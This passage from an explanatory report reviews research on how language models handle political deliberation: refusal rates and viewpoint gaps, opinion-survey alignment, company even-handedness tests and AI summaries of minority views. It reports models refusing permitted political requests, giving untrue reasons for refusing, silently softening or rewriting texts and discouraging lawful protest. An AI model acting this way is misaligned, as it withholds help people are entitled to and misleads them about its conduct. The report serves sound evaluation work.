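Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions, after allowing for variation between models, jurisdictions and targets. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

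The Board counted as refusals any flyer that praised its target and any limerick with no criticism. This catches models that appear to comply but write something else. For the opinion questions, the Board also counted balanced answers that never reached a yes or no. Many hosts would welcome such answers, so the 41 percent overstates how many they would consider a problem.

Refusal rates on the opinion questions were equal, but the answers differed. Models were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, and 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk. A model may therefore discourage protest because of the risk to the user, even though the Board sent its requests from Australia, where such a protest would be legal.

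Models gave unreliable reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying at least once that it couldn't make one about "any other political leader" either. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A participant who saw that explanation might reasonably believe that the tool treated all political leaders alike.

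The Board can't say what caused the difference between jurisdictions. Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate for flyers and limericks, so restrictive laws can't fully explain it. Disputes involving China may also affect refusals.

These results would matter if, for example, a city asked residents whether to end its partnership with a city in China. Opponents of the partnership might get less help writing about the Chinese government's record. The Board found that refusals depend on which government a person criticises, but it didn't request flyers praising the same governments, so we can't tell from its results how the model would treat supporters of the partnership.

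### Encyclopedia articles on social issues

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) kept opinion out of the request as far as they could. Their system, AI Watchman, tells a model to repeat a Wikipedia article word for word. It uses 3,121 articles on 421 topics, mostly subjects the Pew Research Center polls Americans on, plus 20 that Chinese censors restrict. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, models are less likely to refuse because of swearing or insults.

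Between July and September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. The Chinese model DeepSeek had a refusal rate of about 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but about 31 percent on topics sensitive in China.

GPT-5's lower refusal rate than GPT-4.1's may have little to do with politics. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the refusal rates would be roughly 1.2 and 1.1 percent. Length may not be the real reason, though, since GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

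AI Watchman repeats its test about every two weeks, and refusal rates on some topics changed without any announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion articles rose from 0 to 20 percent. Texas legislators were passing a bill about abortion pills that week, but Dai and colleagues can only speculate about a connection. The samples are also small, since the abortion increase came from two articles and the Israel topic had about ten.

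The researchers reran several articles 100 times each on GPT-4.1 to find out whether such changes were random. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular monitoring. A host that tests each comment only once could miss a refusal that most participants would get, or treat a rare refusal as typical.

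### Political content and trained refusals

If models refuse political requests because of their political content, they should refuse less often when that content is removed. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) replaced politically sensitive prompts with a neutral question about whether the model could answer questions on the same topics. The rate of complete refusals fell from 37 to 7 percent for GPT-4o and from 32 to 1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

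The comparison is weaker than it appears from the figures, because the replacement removed the writing task along with the politics. Someone who asks whether a model can discuss a protest movement isn't asking it to write about the movement. Refusals of harmful requests with no political content would probably also fall if the requests were reworded this way. A better test would keep the task the same and change only the subject.

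Training a model to refuse one kind of political request can also affect how it handles legitimate ones. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for propaganda, manipulation and targeted political persuasion. They wanted it to keep answering factual questions about the same political topics, as a public-sector assistant should.

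In one version, refusals of the targeted requests rose from 9 to 85 percent, and unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26 percent to almost zero. But the same model's refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2 to 74 percent, which a developer who checked only the harmful requests would have missed.

The researchers reduced the spillover with matched pairs, in which a harmful and a legitimate request share a topic but differ in intent. They added legitimate requests from such pairs to the training of a separate version of the model, then tested it on 1,539 new pairs. The added training cut refusals of legitimate requests from 33 to 4 percent, but it also cut refusals of harmful ones from 92 to 88 percent. The model answered about 443 more legitimate requests and 64 more harmful ones, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those 64 are.

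What counts as overrefusal also depends on where the host draws the line, which López-Ávila and colleagues describe as a normative choice. Participants in a deliberation are supposed to persuade each other, but a request for help with "the most convincing case against the hostel" may resemble the targeted persuasion that another host would want refused. A vendor that trains one model for both hosts will probably disappoint one of them.

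### A test for the viewpoint gap

A host needs another test to measure the viewpoint gap, which here means the difference in how often a model refuses each side of a debate. The host writes pairs of requests that differ only in the opinion expressed. One request might be "Make this more polite: the hostel should close, because it has made our street worse," and the other "Make this more polite: the hostel should stay, because it has made our street better."

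Weidener and colleagues used similar matching in biology. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, each set with the same task but targets ranging from an ordinary human protein to one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. They checked that requests at different risk levels had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. They finalized the prompts before testing any model and ran each one five times. The wording within a set still varied slightly. A host can mostly avoid this by changing only the words that express the opinion.

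Suppose the city tests 200 such pairs, and closing the hostel is the minority opinion.

| | Majority version refused | Majority version answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority version refused** | 10 | 18 |
| **Minority version answered** | 4 | 168 |

The model refuses 28 of the 200 minority versions (14 percent) and 14 of the 200 majority versions (7 percent), a gap of 7 percentage points. In ten pairs it refuses both versions, which raises both rates equally. The gap therefore comes from the 18 pairs in which it refuses only the minority version and the 4 in which it refuses only the majority version, or (18 − 4)/200.

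The city then has to ask whether chance could explain the result. A sign test uses only the 22 pairs in which the model refused one version and answered the other. If the model favoured neither side, each pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 18 or more heads in 22 tosses is 9,109/4,194,304, or about 0.002. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.004, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 230 tests.

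A low p-value doesn't mean the gap is large. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.5 to 11.5 points. With fewer pairs, the city could easily miss a real gap. If it tested 50 pairs and found that only the minority version was refused in five and only the majority version in one, the gap would be 8 points, but p would be 0.22.

The calculation assumes the pairs are independent. Two hundred rewordings of the complaint about trade would mostly test the same argument 200 times, so the pairs should cover many arguments and styles. Running each pair several times is useful because responses vary, but the city should combine those runs into one result per version before applying the test. If the city tests twenty topics, it should expect about one to show p below 0.05 by chance.

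The city's test needs harmful controls, just as a benchmark does. It could include a threat to burn down the hostel and an equally serious threat against people campaigning to close it. A model that refuses only one is more lenient towards one side's abuse, which a test containing only acceptable opinions wouldn't reveal. Weidener and colleagues also included routine programming tasks that a well-calibrated model should almost never refuse. Similarly, the city could ask the model to correct the spelling in a comment about the hostel's opening hours. If the model refuses that too, it is probably reacting to the hostel as a topic rather than to an opinion about it.

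Some opinions have no exact opposite. "Foreign-born citizens should lose the vote" and "Foreign-born citizens should keep the vote" match in form, but only the first proposes taking away a right. A gap in refusal rates between them counts as overrefusal only if the city's rules allow both. A model that refuses calls to close hostels will do so in every city that uses it, even where most people want them closed. The gap measures how the model treats a position but doesn't show how many people in a given city hold it.

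### What these tests miss in a deliberation tool

A model can avoid an opinion without openly refusing. Dai and colleagues found that some responses offered a "neutral" summary instead of the article or proposed to leave out the graphic parts. Their published refusal rates count such responses only if the model also refused openly. When they asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it instead described the island as an "inalienable part of China". In Weidener and colleagues' test, nine of 18 models hedged but still helped with the riskiest requests, which a count of refusals doesn't show.

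In a deliberation tool, the equivalent would be softened wording. The migrant's comment "A man on Harbour Street told me I was subhuman" might come back as "I have experienced some hostility in the area." An automatic judge would record this as a successful rewording, although it removed the insult, which is her evidence. Someone has to compare the two versions to detect the loss, as the Board did when it checked whether each flyer actually criticised its target. The commenter is probably the best judge of whether a reworded comment still says what she meant.

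Omission is harder to notice because there may be no altered sentence to compare. A summary that leaves out a few comments contains no apology or stock phrase, and a benchmark that sends one request at a time can't detect the omission.

A model may also refuse to process a comment that somebody else wrote. Most overrefusal benchmarks use a person's own request, but a host often asks a model to classify, translate or tone down other people's words. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that when the instructions didn't insist on an answer, Llama 2 13B refused to rate the offensiveness of a text 74 percent of the time, Llama 3 8B 55 percent and Gemma 2 9B 40 percent. These are small, older models, and stricter instructions generally reduced the refusals. *LLM False Refusal Bias*, a summary by the testing-software company Promptfoo, describes models that refuse to detoxify hateful comments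 because they treat the task as a request to produce hate.

Such a refusal may never reach a person. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek sometimes returned an error code instead of a written reply. If a tool sends thousands of comments to a model one by one and skips failed requests, any comment that triggers an error disappears from the analysis, and neither its author nor the host sees a refusal.

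## Do language models reflect the range of opinions people hold?

A model can process every comment without refusing and still misjudge what people think. Suppose the city asks its tool for arguments about the Harbour Street hostel that nobody has raised yet. If the model produces few of the arguments that critics of immigration would use, it will help one side more than the other. The same slant could affect which comments it considers "extreme", or which reasons it adds when it expands a participant's rough draft.

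A model's slant may also influence people's opinions. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues, who had Americans discuss politics with several language models in early 2024. People of every political leaning became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but they had told them to include their "own subjective thoughts", which few hosts of a deliberation would want.

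Researchers have mostly looked for such slants in general-purpose models and chatbots, not in deliberation tools.

### Giving opinion polls to models

Researchers usually give the model a poll question with lettered answers, for example "Should the city admit fewer migrants?" with options from A (strongly agree) to D (strongly disagree). A language model calculates a probability for every word or symbol that could come next, so researchers can take the probabilities of the four letters and rescale them to add up to 100 percent. If the developer doesn't reveal the probabilities, they can ask the question many times and count the answers. Both methods produce a distribution that researchers can compare with the answers of human respondents.

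Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They called the dataset OpinionQA. Their measure of similarity depends on how far respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other:

match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers on the scale, and W is the smallest average number of steps that respondents would have to move. Suppose residents and a model answer the question about migrants as follows.

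| Answer | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 30% | 0% |
| Agree | 20% | 50% |
| Disagree | 20% | 50% |
| Strongly disagree | 30% | 0% |

The 60 percent of residents at the two ends would each have to move one step, so W is 0.6 and the match is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. Despite this high score, the model never gives the answers that most residents chose. Comparing averages would miss this problem because both distributions have the same average.

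Santurkar and colleagues found that the language models they tested gave answers that differed from those of Americans about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Some models also gave far less varied answers than people do. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to express only the dominant opinion of certain groups, and expressed approval of Biden more than 99 percent of the time. A model like this may reproduce what most left-wing residents think of the hostel and still leave out the views of left-wing residents who disagree.

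*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to international surveys with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved towards that country's but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

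The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports on political quizzes given to seven chatbots, two of them openly political. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had changed little in response to the shift in Washington's politics.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

A quiz makes a chatbot take positions it might never take in ordinary use. Most of the chatbots Brookings tested have safeguards against taking political sides, but the researchers found these easy to get around. The quiz results therefore don't show how often a chatbot would volunteer an opinion.

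*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models gave substantially different answers when they did not have to choose from a list. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question and with the instruction that forced a choice. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner) tested 43 models and found the more basic problem that many answers depended on the order and labels of the options. Randomising the order made the answers close to evenly spread across the options. A model that answers almost at random will appear to match whichever human group is most evenly divided.

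Newer models may answer more consistently, but Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found that a model's answer probabilities for a single question can still shift when the researcher reverses or relabels the options. They therefore draw conclusions only from averages over many questions. A host should be equally wary of a screenshot of a model's one bad answer about migrants, since rewording the question might well produce a different answer.

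Researchers can also ask people to judge the slant of a model's ordinary responses. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models give more neutral responses, which more users trusted. Such ratings come closer to what participants in a deliberation would experience. But readers may approve of a response that omits an argument they have never heard.

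### Suppression and misrepresentation

Zahraei and colleagues compared 26 models' answers with survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with 1.53 million responses in total. They classed 29 questions as sensitive because developers often train models to be careful about the subjects, which include homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance. They classed another 47 as benign, such as how important family is to the respondent.

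Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, refused 23.9 percent of the sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of the benign ones. Some refusals of benign questions are reasonable, such as when a model is asked about its family, so the difference of 11.5 percentage points is a better measure of excess caution. That difference ranged from close to zero for GPT-5 to 37.6 points for ALLaM-7B, an Arabic-specialised model. GPT-5 also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions, so a model doesn't have to refuse more to be accurate. Larger models didn't refuse significantly more than smaller ones, and the researchers attribute the differences between models to training.

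A model that refuses has still calculated probabilities for the possible answers. The researchers took these probabilities at the moment of refusal, found the average answer they implied and compared it with the survey:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest answer − lowest answer)

On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld when they refused had an accuracy of 0.718, slightly higher than the 0.690 for the answers they gave. On a scale from 1 to 10, the withheld answers missed the survey average by about 2.5 points and the given answers by about 2.8, so neither group was very close to public opinion.

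The two figures come from different sets of questions and countries, because each model refused some and answered others. The refused questions could be easier to predict, for instance if nearly everyone in a country gives the same answer about homosexuality. Zahraei and colleagues reply that the moderately sensitive questions showed no such gap, and that 19 of the 23 models with safety-related training showed it on the sensitive ones. But the gap in average accuracy disappeared when they used a wider set of 222 questions, which three language models had helped to choose, so the finding depends heavily on the 29 questions.

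The researchers distinguish two ways a model can fail. In suppression, the model's probabilities are reasonably close to public opinion, but it declines to answer. Eleven of the 29 questions fit this pattern. Questions about LGBTQ+ people had the highest refusal rate of any topic, at 42 percent, although the answers models did give were fairly accurate. In misrepresentation, the model answers readily but gets public opinion wrong. Nine questions, mostly about gender equality, fit this pattern. On the remaining nine, models seldom refused and were fairly accurate.

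A host can sometimes reduce suppression by rewording the question. Models refused less often and answered more accurately when the researchers asked how an average person from a country would respond than when they asked the model to imagine being that person. Developers can also change the examples that teach a model when to refuse. Neither remedy corrects misrepresentation, because neither adds information the model lacks. The researchers expect that only training data from the region will correct it. A host who can't control training could instead give the model local survey results or the participants' own comments.

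Suppose city staff ask a model what objections Algerian residents might have to a new family centre. If the model declines, staff know there is a problem and can rephrase the question. If it lists six plausible objections that few of those residents hold, staff may put them in the briefing materials without checking. A test that counts only refusals would score the second response higher.

The successful rewording, which asked about the average person, brought the models' average answer closer to the public's. But it also made their full distribution of answers too narrow, which moved it slightly further from the public's. In a deliberation, that loss matters more than the gain, because the host can usually find out what most people think but may need help anticipating dissent.

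Switching to Arabic, Persian or Turkish reduced accuracy by 0.05 on average, perhaps because models are generally weaker in those languages. Models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions when asked in Arabic, compared with 46.5 percent in English. A host that translates its prompts into Arabic to include Iraqi and Sudanese residents might therefore get answers that distinguish less between the two groups.

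Refusals can also hide which groups the models serve poorly if an evaluation scores only the answers. Of the 16 countries, the models' answers were most accurate for Palestine (0.73) and least accurate for Algeria (0.53), but Palestine also had the highest refusal rate, 35 percent.

Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the opinions in the surveys, some of which favor restricting women's rights. In most deliberation tools, the model needs to be able to report that people hold these opinions, but it doesn't need to express them as its own. If it can't report them, the host will be unprepared when participants bring them up.

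### How OpenAI and Anthropic test even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic don't try to make their models' answers match a population. They test whether a model treats opposing political positions alike.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover too little of what people use chatbots for. Its own test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the responses for five kinds of bias:

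- dismissing the user's opinion, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- emphasising one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. The models were more biased when the questions were emotionally charged, and charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity the most. This matters for a host because people in a dispute over a migrant hostel rarely write in neutral terms.

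OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were political, up to 1 percent of the political responses could show signs of bias. The rate among political responses is more relevant to a deliberation tool, where nearly every response is political.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test closer to the one for the viewpoint gap. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing political positions, such as two requests for a persuasive essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the responses to each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Refusal rates ranged from almost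 zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4.

A company that grades its own model with its own model has a conflict of interest, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92 percent of the pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on only 85 percent in a similar test. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A participant who asked for the case against the hostel and received only a polite acknowledgement would be unlikely to consider that equal treatment.

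The overall score also doesn't show which side the errors favour. A score of 95 percent means that roughly 68 of the 1,350 pairs are uneven. As with the viewpoint gap, a host that repeats the test should count how many of these favour each side.

Whether a response should mention opposing views depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 46 percent of responses and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Anthropic treats acknowledging them as a sign of balance, which is right for a briefing that every participant will read. But a resident who asks for help writing her own comment may not want it to include her opponents' arguments.

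Even-handedness, like refusal, depends on the system prompt. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own website, which includes instructions to be balanced, but companies that build on Claude write their own prompts and don't have to include such instructions. The test also dealt mainly with American politics and examined one response at a time, so it is weak evidence of how even-handed Claude would be in a long discussion in Germany.

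Later models scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also says that three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, are helping to review how the models handle free expression. An outside review could be more informative than a one-point increase in the score, particularly if it covers countries whose parties don't divide on issues the way US parties do.

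### When a model may take a side

OpenAI has for some time treated objectivity as the default in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version in which the company explicitly endorsed intellectual freedom, the principle that people should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values, which include faithfulness to human intent, listed first, and human agency.

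Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that users and developers have to request a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model should not choose one by guessing what the user prefers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

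This default suits a deliberation fairly well. A resident who asks for the strongest case against the hostel has requested a viewpoint and should get help. A resident who asks what the hostel costs should get a neutral answer, even if all her earlier comments opposed it. The host still has to decide whose request counts when requests conflict, for instance if the city tells the model to stay neutral and a participant wants a one-sided comment. The host also has to test how the model behaves, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

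### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes letting the people in a dispute judge whether an AI is neutral. He argues that a neutral AI can sometimes change people's minds. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model would have to hide good arguments or even lie. In Stray's view, a change of mind may be legitimate if better arguments persuaded the person, but it is not if the model left out important information.

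His alternative is "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of a controversial question should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side. To measure this, a host would show several answers to people on both sides and ask whether each one represents their view fairly, given that it may represent other views too.

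Suppose 950 participants want the hostel to stay and 50 want it to close. The city has a model write three versions of a short briefing.

| Briefing | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | All participants who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 87.5% |
| B | 72% | 70% | 71.9% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A simple vote would choose A, which most opponents consider unfair. A loses under maximum equal approval, which counts percentages within each side and so gives 50 people as much influence as 950. This protects a minority opinion without requiring the briefing to present the sides as equal in size, since opponents can approve a text that says only 5 percent of participants agree with them.

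C would win if equal percentages were strictly required, although both sides like B better. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. By that standard, B wins because at least 70 percent of each side approve of it. This version is more sensible, particularly for small groups like these, where one opponent's answer changes the opponents' figure by two points and exact equality is mostly luck.

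A small side can also abuse the rule. Suppose most opponents reject any briefing that gives the supporters' reasons. If 95 percent of supporters and 10 percent of opponents approve one version, and 30 percent of supporters and 12 percent of opponents approve another, the rule selects the second. One more opponent then gets a text they think is fair, but 617 fewer supporters do. The host could instead require a minimum level of approval from every side and choose the version with the most overall support among those that meet it, but it would have to set the minimum before anyone sees the drafts.

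It would also have to decide who counts as a side. If any three people can count as a side, three stubborn participants can block every briefing, but if only large groups qualify, the rule doesn't protect the rarest opinions. Stray compares his proposal to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, but Wikipedia gives opinions space in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources and may leave out those that hardly anyone holds.

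The rule has more trouble with disputes about facts. Suppose opponents say crime on Harbour Street has doubled since the hostel opened, but police records show no change. A briefing that reports both the claim and the records gets approval from 85 percent of supporters and 45 percent of opponents. A second briefing reports only the claim and gets 65 percent from each side. Maximum equal approval selects the second briefing. Stray's own objection to AI that never persuades applies here, because the rule would reward a model for withholding relevant information.

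Stray concedes that the process won't always give an ideal result, and calls it a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge". A host could treat the police records as such knowledge, require every version to include them and use approval only to choose among those versions. The companies also make allowances for facts in their tests. OpenAI doesn't count factual disagreement as dismissing the user's opinion, and Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate on any topic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that a model that keeps to the facts may still look partisan when they favour one side.

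Somebody also has to decide which facts are settled. The city runs the hostel, so opponents have some reason to distrust the evidence the city chooses, and police records leave out incidents that nobody reported. A good briefing would include what the records count and the fact that some residents feel less safe. It would leave out the claim that crime has doubled, even if opponents then disapproved of the briefing.

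## What happens to minority opinions in AI summaries and common-ground statements?

Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the Harbour Street hostel, and 950 want it to stay while 50 want it to close. The filter and the model accept all the opponents' comments, but the council will read a one-page text instead of the comments themselves. Whether that page includes the opponents' view depends partly on what the city asks its tool to write. A summary describes what participants said. A common-ground statement is a text that as many of them as possible can endorse, which is a reason to leave out anything divisive. A tool can also write a set of statements, each expressing the opinion of a different part of the group.

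### Summaries by language models

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including representativeness, or how well it reflected their own opinion. The dataset, DeliberationBank, comes from online surveys, so participants never discussed the questions with each other.

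The researchers used the ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to compare summaries by 18 language models. To test whether summaries treat minority opinions worse, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about President Trump's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives.

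Minority opinions were identified in two ways. Participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Separately, software looked for statistical outliers, opinions unlike the others on the same side of the tariff question or on the same theme. The table shows how much lower each group scored on representativeness than everyone else.

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
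|---|---|---|
| Self-described minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random group of the same size as the outliers | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The random groups scored almost the same as everyone else, so the small size of a minority doesn't explain its lower scores. When the researchers looked for outliers on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036. It ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so a host is unlikely to solve the problem by switching models.

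One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale. On the five-point scale, the largest gap is therefore about two-thirds of a point, and the gaps for outliers are between a quarter and a third of a point. An average loss of 0.3 points could mean that summaries represent every unusual opinion slightly worse. It could also mean that they represent nine in ten unusual opinions as well as any others but omit the tenth, whose author would rate the summary three points lower. The second is worse for a deliberation, and the averages can't distinguish the two.

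The two methods mostly picked out different people. Fewer than one in ten of the participants in either minority were in both. One person who felt in the minority wrote, much like many others, that it was unclear whether tariffs would help and that more data was needed. One person the software flagged as an outlier argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The software compared people only with others on the same side, so this argument was rare, but the position it supported may not have been.

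Neither method would reliably find the 50 opponents of the hostel. Some may assume that most people agree with them, and those who make the usual complaint about trade would not stand out from the other opponents. A city that wants to know how its summary treats the opponents should compare the two sides' scores directly.

The scores are uncertain because they come from DeliberationJudge, whose ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect. That is moderate, though higher than the best general-purpose model's 0.20 or so. If DeliberationJudge tended to underrate summaries whenever someone's opinion was unusual, its scores would show a gap even for a fair summary. The random groups wouldn't reveal this bias, because they consist mostly of ordinary opinions. A stronger test would be to have people with minority opinions rate the summaries.

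The paper is also inconsistent about whether the order of the comments matters. Its introduction lists order bias among the findings, and Enríquez and colleagues repeat the claim. But its results show no consistent pattern. For the two models the researchers examined, opinions near the top scored no better than those further down. A city can check its own tool for order bias by shuffling the comments and summarising them again.

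Comparing a draft with a summary that staff already trust may not reveal a missing opinion. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research finding that systems may suppress minority viewpoints even when their summaries are similar in meaning. A draft that matches 19 of the trusted summary's 20 sentences will get a high similarity score, even if the missing sentence was the only one about the opponents.

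### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built, writes common-ground statements. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with British participants, usually in groups of five. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long.
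2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeated steps 2 and 3 to produce several winning drafts.
4. Participants ranked these finalists themselves, and the same voting rule selected one.
5. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the selected statement.
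6. The system used the opinions, the critiques and the selected statement to draft revised statements, and participants ranked the new finalists.
7. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. If most people prefer one draft to each of the others, that draft wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants didn't talk to each other or read each other's opinions, so a dissenter could persuade the others only through what the model included in the group statement.

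The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a participant whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside judges rated its statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The comparison is good evidence that people like the machine's statements, but it doesn't show that the machine serves dissenters better than an amateur mediator does.

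The critiques made a difference. In three further experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. To rule out a preference for whichever statement came last, the researchers had the machine generate some revisions without the critiques. Groups ranked those revisions lower.

Groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, rose by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Opinions moved towards the majority overall, although dissenters won people over fairly often. The initial majority gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

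### How much weight dissenters received

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much the group statements reflected each side. They converted every opinion and group statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used them to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". A statement's position shows what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce it. If the minority is at 0 and the majority at 1, a statement at 0.64 gives the minority a weight of 0.36.

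Dissenters made up 29 percent of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals mainly to the majority, so the minority objects and the revision moves towards their view.

That is encouraging, but a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons. A statement that "there are good arguments on both sides" would fall near the middle and give the minority a weight of about 0.5 without including any of its arguments. In a group of five, the minority is also one or two people, or 20 to 40 percent, so the result may not hold for the hostel's opponents, who are 5 percent of a much larger group.

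The researchers vetted the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments but kept some divisive subjects, including asylum policy and Brexit. The machine doesn't moderate what people write, and Tessler and colleagues warn that harmful opinions may lead to a harmful group statement. A city would have to filter opinions before the machine receives them, and would risk wrongly removing some.

### Majority rule and the alternative of a veto

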